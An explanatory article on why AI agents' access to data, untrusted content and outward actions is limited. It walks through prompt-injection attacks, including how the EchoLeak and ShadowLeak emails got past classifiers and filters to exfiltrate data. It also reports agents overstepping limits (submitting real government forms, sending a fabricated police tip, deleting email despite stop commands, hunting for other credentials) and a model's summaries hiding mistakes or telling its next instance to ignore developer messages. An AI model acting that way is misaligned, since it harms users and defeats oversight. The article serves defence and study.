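# Access limits for AI agents handling confidential data and untrusted external content

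## How AI agents work and why their access is limited

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read, write, send or run things for a user. While an ordinary chatbot answers a question with text, an agent can search a mailbox, open web pages, edit a spreadsheet and email the result to a colleague, choosing the steps itself. The companies that build agents, and the organisations that use them, often keep them away from confidential files, block them from the open internet, or make them wait for a person's permission before acting. Each of these limits makes an agent less useful, and the reasons for accepting them come mostly from the way agents run.

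### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The user types a request, and the program around the model, called the harness, adds it to the context, which is all the text the model receives before each step. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, such as opening a page or sending an email. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

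A model only writes text and executes nothing itself, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains. *How coding agents work*, by the software developer Simon Willison, gives an example in which the developer's instructions tell the model to write a specially marked line whenever it needs the weather. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes that line with the city's name in it. The harness picks out the line, looks up the weather and pastes "61°, Partly cloudy" into the conversation, and the model continues from there. The harness is the natural place for limits because every action an agent takes passes through it, and it controls both what text enters the context and which requested calls run.

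Models also keep no memory from one step to the next, so the harness resends the whole history each time. A session is one run of an agent with one continuous context. Whatever enters the context stays there until the session ends or the harness condenses the history to save space, so a web page that the agent opened at its second step can still influence what it does at its fortieth.

### Why instructions and data get mixed up

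The context combines the developer's rules, the user's request and text from strangers' web pages in one sequence of tokens (the numbered fragments of text that a model processes). The same layers of the network handle all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out. Developers label the parts by source, and Bolin lists the labels in Codex as system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model gives them priority only because it was trained to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models often give the labels too little weight because they infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds. A model can therefore treat a command on a web page as having the user's authority if it reads like something a user would write.

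Attackers exploit this with prompt injection: they place instructions in content the agent reads so that it does something its user did not ask for. Willison coined the term in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is falsely reassuring. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. They can't separate the two in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may well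 comply.

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and may never see the injected text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection, because they see an embarrassing chatbot answer as the model vendor's problem and overlook the risk to their own users' data.

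Developers train models to ignore commands in outside content, mark that content off from the rest, and run filters that look for attacks. These defences help. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become less vulnerable to blunt commands, and that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. Attackers have responded with messages closer to ordinary fraud, such as a plausible work email that mentions last Thursday's meeting and assures the assistant that it has full authorisation. Detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie. Some products advertise a 95% catch rate, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. His judgement seems fair, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until a version gets through. OpenAI considers a full solution unlikely ever to arrive, according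 to Fortune (2025).

The problem may not stay this bad. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee does. Even so, companies do not give human employees unlimited powers. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive that worker, so the employer also installs a system that caps refunds whether or not the worker spots the lie. David C reaches the same conclusion from a security perspective, arguing that designers should assume someone will eventually confuse the model and should focus on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what it can do afterwards.

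### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison named three capabilities that together expose an agent's data to theft, and called them the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Security specialists call the last step exfiltration, the transfer of confidential data to someone not entitled to it. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

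In a hypothetical case, Marta buys timber for a small furniture maker, and her AI assistant can read her mailbox and the company's shared drive and send email. She asks it to summarise a supplier's latest message. The model requests the message, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the context. The message contains news of a 4% price rise on oak and a later delivery date. Below the signature, a paragraph in white text on a white background contains instructions to find the firm's contract with a rival supplier and email it to a given address for a "price reconciliation". The supplier may not have written this paragraph, since someone may have broken into its mailbox. The context now contains two requests, and the model may act on both. If it does, its next two calls find the contract on the drive and email it, and then it writes an accurate summary of the oak prices that gives Marta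 no reason to suspect anything.

If the assistant has no access to the private data and sees only this message, its summary is as good as before. It has no contract to fetch if the hidden paragraph tells it to, and it could leak only text the attacker already has. But it can no longer tell Marta whether her contract allows a 4% rise or what she paid for oak last spring, which are probably the things she most wants to know.

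Taking away untrusted content is more restrictive, because the supplier's email is itself untrusted and the assistant can't do the task without it. Marta has to read her outside mail herself, though the assistant can still compare contracts and draft letters from internal files. Even then, untrusted text may reach the assistant. If Marta pastes the email into the chat, the hidden paragraph can come with it. Almost any office file could also contain something an outsider wrote. The shared drive, for example, may hold a quotation that the supplier sent as a PDF last month.

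For this task, outward communication is the easiest capability to give up. The assistant reads the email, checks the contract and tells Marta that the rise is too high. She then writes the reply herself, and she cannot have the assistant rebook the delivery on the haulier's website. Blocking email alone is not enough. Willison notes that any web request can also send data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks, since a web address can contain stolen text. The window that displays Marta's summary must therefore not load remote images. Willison adds that when researchers report such leaks in commercial products, vendors usually fix them by blocking the route the data took out.

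Users who connect their own tools get no such help, and they can assemble the trifecta without noticing. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that combined all three elements by itself. It could access private code, publish changes, and read public bug reports that anyone could file.

The trifecta is a rule about data theft and doesn't cover other harms. Even if the assistant had no way to send anything out, the hidden paragraph could still corrupt its summary, for instance by making it report that the supplier has a new bank account. The hidden text doesn't have to look like a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) observes that an attacker's text can also pass for other parts of the context. An assistant with no access to secrets could still send an offensive reply in Marta's name.

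### Three limits on access and action

Organisations limit agents in three places. Limits on confidential data apply an old security principle called least privilege. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, this means a system should restrict the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". For example, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends that someone who wants an agent in its web browser, Atlas, to research a holiday should run it logged out of their accounts if the task needs no login.

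A limit on untrusted content restricts what the agent may read, perhaps to a list of approved sites or to documents from inside the organisation. David C relays a more flexible idea from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which the agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the content it is processing. Marta's assistant could open the supplier's email, but from then on it would have only the supplier's access, which does not include the shared drive. Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule for agents, starts from a similar trade-off.

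The remaining limit is on acting without a person. The agent must wait for human approval before it takes a consequential action, which is a tool call that changes something or sends something out rather than only reading. Marta's assistant keeps all its abilities under this limit, but before it sends the contract, she sees a box with a strange address and an attachment she never asked for. Approvals take her time and attention, and the agent sits idle until she answers. The protection also depends on how carefully she reads the box, and approval fatigue can make her less careful over time.

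A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent can use only certain files and network connections, regardless of the model's output. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as an alternative to constant permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The boundaries are set in advance, and the agent works freely within them. Anthropic later distinguished more sharply between supervising what an agent does and restricting what it can do. Sandboxes also have gaps. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers only the tool that runs commands on the user's computer, and tools from other makers must enforce their own restrictions.

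### Dangerous actions without an attacker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists prompt injection as one of four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. So an agent may not be safe acting alone even if it reads no outside content.

Another is overreach, in which an agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, without any attacker's influence. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behaviour. In one case from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error halfway through a task and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Overreach is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

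An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared system for a test system or someone else's branch for its own. The last of the four reasons is that the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tested every model for it before release.

Least privilege and sandboxes help less against overreach and honest mistakes than against theft. The agent that deletes the wrong branches is using access it needs for its ordinary work, and it can do this damage without any data leaving the organisation. Someone who knows what the user meant also needs to check the particular action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United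 Kingdom, recommends all three limits. It says organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data, should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should require human approval before high-impact actions such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. It also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent left to decide this would not ask for approval if it wrongly believed it already had permission.

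## Email assistants that could be made to leak private data

In 2025 two security companies showed that attacks much like the one on Marta's assistant worked on commercial products. One targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and the other deep research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. In both cases an outsider only had to send an email. The researchers told Microsoft and OpenAI privately, and both companies fixed the flaws before the details became public.

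### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found the Copilot flaw and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Copilot answers a question by first searching for relevant material, which could come from the user's mailbox, stored files, Office documents, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot added whatever it found to the context with the question. Because the mailbox also held emails from strangers, Copilot might retrieve one for a question about, say, parental leave. The context then held the stranger's instructions alongside internal documents, and anything in it could leak, including the earlier conversation.

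"Zero-click" means the user didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still depended on the user asking Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, though the researchers found ways to make retrieval more likely.

The data left through an image in Copilot's answer. The window displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, and the image's web address contained the stolen text. Fetching the image provided the outward channel that the lethal trifecta requires, which Copilot may have seemed to lack because it could not send email by itself.

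Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier checked incoming content for prompt injections, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and images could load only from an approved list of sites. The researchers got past all three. They worded the email as if for its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier missed it. The link filter did not recognise every way of writing a link. The approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch other web addresses on request, and this service passed the data on to the attacker's server. The email could also stop Copilot from citing it as a source, so the user had little reason to suspect it.

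Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. The copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action required from users. According to Ravia, Microsoft also confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft still rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

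Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Stripping links and images blocks a particular route for leaking data. The options also protect against routes nobody has found yet, because they remove the untrusted content itself, but they make Copilot less useful than stripping does. Before the fix, Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

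Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. That is generous, since EchoLeak was a research demonstration with no known victims. Willison (2025), in a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, saw it as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly, and more defensibly, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or were tightly restricted in which data they could extract, while EchoLeak had neither limitation.

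### The email attack on ChatGPT's deep research

Deep research works on a question for five to thirty minutes and can use the web as well as Gmail and other accounts that users connect. In June 2025 the security company Radware found that a single email could make it send personal details from the mailbox to an outside server. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) explains that the instructions in the email could be invisible to the recipient, as they were in Marta's case.

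OpenAI later used this attack, the email about last Thursday's meeting, as its example of prompt injection that resembles ordinary fraud. OpenAI reports that the attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked deep research to go through the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process.

According to Radware's technical report, also titled *ShadowLeak*, the researchers arrived at the office style by trial and error. They began with direct instructions to send the data out, which the agent refused, and ended up with a follow-up note about a restructuring that included routine tasks for the HR and finance departments. The harmful step appeared among these tasks as a compliance check on an employee. HR staff often look up employees' details, and the user had just asked for everything relevant to new employees, so a conscientious assistant might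 well have taken the check as part of its job.

OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch such text. This email contained only ordinary requests and no giveaway phrase, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. To detect its false claims, a filter would need information about whether the meeting took place, whether the company used such a compliance system, and who owned the web address, and OpenAI points out that filters often lack this context. In Marta's case, a filter would need the information that her firm does not do "price reconciliations" by sending one supplier's contract to another.

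The 50% figure describes this attack on the 2025 product and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against current models. Radware also reports a success rate of roughly half for a simple version in its advisory, and claims 100% in repeated tests of a refined version in its technical report. Neither company gives the number of attempts. The difference between 50% and 100% matters little when an attacker can keep trying.

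Deep research opened the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, whereas in EchoLeak the request started in the window on the employee's screen. An employer monitoring its own network and computers therefore had almost no chance of seeing the Deep research leak. Radware also found no effective limit on which addresses the agent could open, although ChatGPT did restrict where the images in its answers could come from. Limiting the addresses a research agent can open is hard because opening unfamiliar pages is most of what it does. A user could have avoided this attack by connecting the agent to either the mailbox or the web, but not both, though it then couldn't have produced reports that needed both.

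Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware's account does not describe the fix, but OpenAI now checks outgoing links in deep research for information from the conversation, and asks the user or blocks the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the episode is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

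### How common real attacks are

Only email providers can search the world's mailboxes for hidden instructions, so researchers have counted them on public web pages instead. In April 2026 Google published a study based on Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google searched for known prompt injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and then had people review the results. Many matches were false alarms from articles about prompt injection. The real ones included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few crude attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

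Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague (2026) give firmer numbers in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl and found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Site operators had placed most of these on their own sites, often to defend them. About 4,100 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were traps to expose automated visitors. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to disrupt any system reading the page, mostly by making it produce garbage.

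Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract data: nine targeted the developer's instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These counts probably understate the danger to an email assistant. Both studies searched for familiar phrases, so they would tend to miss injections written like office memos, as in the two attacks of 2025. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. An attacker who wants one company's contracts has no reason to post instructions on a public page when they can email them to the company.

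Attempts to steal money are easier to find. The security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another requested a secret API key, a credential that gives software access to a service. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani judged the payment instructions too specific to be just a probe. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites designed to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

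Malicious injections are increasing, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Google measured a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not publish the totals behind the percentage. Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and suspected organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Shared wording alone is weak evidence of such tools, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all their cases, including the defensive ones. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

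A hidden payment instruction on a web page is an attempted theft. Proving a loss would require evidence that an agent read the instruction, obeyed it and sent the money or data. The web scans cannot provide this because they record what pages contain, not what happened to visitors. Microsoft has said that nobody exploited the EchoLeak flaw. The absence of known victims is less reassuring for deep research, because a victim's security staff would have had almost nothing to find.

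### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also disclose confidential data when everyone involved is honest. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to reply to the supplier about the price of oak. The draft might include the highest price she would pay, because that figure was in the notes the assistant read.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents for this kind of mistake. They built a simulated workspace with a messenger, calendar, maps, to-do list, code editor and shop. They also wrote 28 everyday requests, which a search program expanded into 117 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent could see some items it had to pass on and others the recipient should not get. In one example, the user wants to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal purchases. The agent failed if its message disclosed any item it should have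 withheld. An automatic text matcher and a second model scored the results, and two people who checked a tenth of the benchmark largely agreed with them.

On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it was supposed to in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. An agent can therefore be useful and leak fairly rarely, but its success at the task is a poor predictor of how often it leaks.

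The averages overstate how often agents would leak in ordinary use. The search program favoured scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked, so the set consists of hard cases by design. Goel and Gurevych treat the rates as a way to rank agents, not as forecasts. They also found that three simple interventions made the agents more useful and cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among runs in which the agent attempted the task.

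In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a test closer to a company's daily business, without selecting cases for leaks. They created 125 simulated office tasks, each normally with four pieces of information the recipient needed and four that were confidential. The nine models, mostly older than those in Goel and Gurevych's test, disclosed at least one confidential item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but passed on only 53% of the necessary information. GPT-5 passed on 93% and leaked in 27.8% of cases. Models that passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate.

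Messages to superiors leaked more often than messages to subordinates, and messages to outsiders generally leaked less than internal ones. The models seem able to distinguish outsiders from colleagues to some extent, but they are worse at identifying what a particular colleague should know. People do not always agree about that either; human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels for which items were confidential or necessary 82.5% to 95% of the time.

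Blocking outside content would not prevent any of these leaks, because the agent mistakenly discloses information from the user's own files to a recipient the user chose. Marta could deny the assistant access to her notes on acceptable prices, but then it could not help her negotiate. Or she could read each draft before it is sent, and she would probably notice her top price in a letter to the supplier.

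## Agents that acted when they should have asked

Marta can check a draft only if the assistant stops and shows it to her. In 2025 and 2026, several agents that no attacker had influenced went ahead when they should have stopped. They overreached or made honest mistakes, two of the four reasons Anthropic lists for dangerous actions. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models and from the mailbox of a researcher at Meta.

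### Claude's submissions to live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions by Claude models in tests and in the company's own work. Some of the tests ran on the open internet, so a mistake could reach a real organisation. In several cases Claude bypassed restrictions on data or systems without permission. Other cases, involving web forms, show more clearly when an agent should ask, because filling in a form is routine but sending it is consequential.

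An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. The instructions apparently didn't cover what to do without the practice copy. A person would probably have reported the problem, but the model treated the real website as another way to finish the job.

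A State Department official separately said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 nonimmigrant visa applications through the department's website in August 2025 and one more in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026, but the department's dates seem more reliable. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. They may belong to the practice-form case, though Anthropic did not name the agency in that case. The official's count did not include the model's instructions, so it is unclear whether the model broke a rule about submitting or had no such rule.

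In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had an explicit instruction to stop before the final submission. It submitted anyway, several times, because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction covered the final submission but left the model to work out which click that was. Some websites show a summary page before they accept a form and others accept it at once, and visitors often can't tell which will happen until they click.

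Haiku 4.5 also sent the false police tip. On 18 July 2026 it was running an automated test, making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

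The instructions for this test were mostly prohibitions. Claude was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The blank contact fields suggest that the model kept to the ban on personal data. Deciding whether an invented witness statement is destructive takes judgement, and the model either judged wrongly or never considered the question. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, and concedes that the instructions were imprecise, according to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*. A ban on submitting forms would have covered this case, but nobody can list every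 harmful thing an agent could do on a random web page.

### Persistence, late notice and the official response

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* explains that the company partly blames its training, which rewards a model for completing tasks. If a workaround earns the reward by mistake, the model learns it and may use it elsewhere. Many of the tasks were also ambiguous or impossible.

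Persistence is a good explanation for what happened on the practice form, but it doesn't explain Haiku 4.5's two mistakes, because nothing blocked the model on the police page, and in the other test it misjudged where the form ended. Training a model to give up sooner might not have prevented either mistake.

Anthropic also says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The known outcomes support this, but the website's spam filter is what kept the police tip from reaching investigators. The police said their safeguards did not make the fabrication any less serious.

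The department also called the delay in telling it about the tip "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the department on 7 October. Anthropic had started reviewing its test records in July, but it looked at cybersecurity tests before ordinary web tasks. If the State Department's dates are right, it waited about 14 months to hear about the first 19 applications.

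The White House used stronger language than Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety. The statement described "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Officials said AI companies must now notify affected parties and address such incidents. The statement calls this "not optional", but PJ Media notes that it specifies no penalty for a company that fails to report.

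### What offline testing costs

Anthropic had already cut live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. In October it extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and built tools to detect and block such actions. The tools blocked every reported case in testing, a modest result because the company already knew about those cases. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customers' products.

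An offline test can't send a false tip to anyone, but it contains only what its builders thought to include. Haiku 4.5 expected a confirmation page that a real website didn't have. Someone building an imitation of the site might well have added the page and never discovered the problem. Customers will still send their agents to real websites, so they may be the first to encounter problems that offline tests miss. Offline results are also harder to compare across models, because the public web-search tests developers use for this run on the live internet by default.

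A less realistic test may also change how the model behaves. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a risk report in which Anthropic says its models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that newer models are better at spotting invented data and obstacles that seem planted, so a test may look artificial to them even if it looked real to the previous generation.

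Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* covers six incident reports that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one incident, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's local files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public service for the others to download. In another, a model uploaded a photograph from its task to use an outside image-search service, without the user's authorisation. If the files had been confidential, both uploads would have been leaks. OpenAI traced the spreadsheet incident partly to a faulty file setup, which it repaired, and it later turned off live internet access during training.

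### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent had worked well on a small trial inbox, but on her real one it started deleting emails.

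Yue described the incident on 23 February 2026 in a post that ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces. The agent ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue as saying she watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, so it probably did delete some.

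Yue's explanation was compaction, in which the harness condenses a context that has grown too long for the model. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She was not certain that this fully explained the incident. She had earlier deleted all the standing instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed one.

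### Instructed stops and enforced stops

Compaction can make a careful request dangerous by dropping a condition the user set. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to draft replies to 300 supplier emails and to send nothing until she has read them. The context is full by the two-hundredth email, so the harness condenses it to a few paragraphs, which include her request to answer the suppliers and the fact that 200 drafts are ready. If the summary leaves out her request to wait, the model has no other record of it. Sending the drafts would then seem like the obvious next step, and the model would be following the instructions it still has.

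An enforced stop works differently because the rule is in the harness, which has a list of tools that need approval, including the one that sends email. When the model requests that tool, the harness holds the call, shows Marta the message and runs nothing until she answers. Compaction can't remove the list because it is not part of the context, so the stop still works even if the model loses Marta's instruction to show her the drafts. An attacker's email can't remove the list either, provided the agent has no tool for changing the harness's settings.

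The same distinction applies to stopping an agent that is already running. The model has to interpret a typed "stop" like any other message, but a stop button in the harness can block all further calls regardless of what the model writes next.

A developer can protect an instruction from compaction by having the harness add it again after every summary. This would help when a model forgets an instruction, but not when it misapplies one, as Haiku 4.5 did. It had been told to stop before the final submission, but thought the final page was still to come. An enforced stop can prevent both kinds of failure.

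The harness can enforce a rule only if it recognises the action. An email tool that deletes messages is easy to put on a list. If the agent can also run commands on the computer, it may be able to delete the same messages that way, so the list has to cover those commands too. Web forms are harder because the click that files a visa application can look like any other click. Google's approach to browsing agents requires the user to confirm before the agent sends a message or form, according to Centrum.cz. Such a rule, if the software enforced it, would have held the police tip for confirmation. In an automated test with nobody to confirm, the harness would have to refuse the submission, and testers would learn nothing about what happens afterwards.

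Yue could also have applied the principle of least privilege by giving her agent read-only access to the mailbox. The agent could still have suggested what to delete, which was all she had asked for at that stage, but she would have had to delete the emails herself.

Summaries can also gain instructions that the user never gave. In one of OpenAI's September incidents, an unreleased model had added unrelated instructions to 27 of its working summaries, including an instruction for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote itself notes to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that model's training, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure concealment rather than overreach, but they are another reason to store a rule about waiting outside the text that the model rewrites.

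### How often current models overreach

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* argues that such tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would exceed its scope.

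Newer models have done better on tests of destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time on one test, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. On a harder test, in which the testers supplied the opening of each coding session, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of sessions and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. Mythos Preview's failure rate therefore depended heavily on the test set-up.

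Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long session contains many. At 200 completions per session, a rate just under 0.01% could affect almost 2% of sessions, assuming the cases were spread evenly.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 more closely resemble the work Marta's assistant does. One group of tests places agents in realistic work environments and measures whether they take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

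Results in ordinary use may differ from those in tests, and are sometimes better. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in ordinary use, so the workplace result is probably a real improvement, even if the exact rates differ outside the test.

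In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. These omissions matter for human approval because a user who isn't told that a file was missing has little reason to ask what the agent used instead. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

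## Meta's Rule of Two for agent permissions

An organisation can't put a person behind every step an agent takes, so it needs a way to decide which agents may work alone. Meta published one on 31 October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
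- It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a database record.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the agent must work under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

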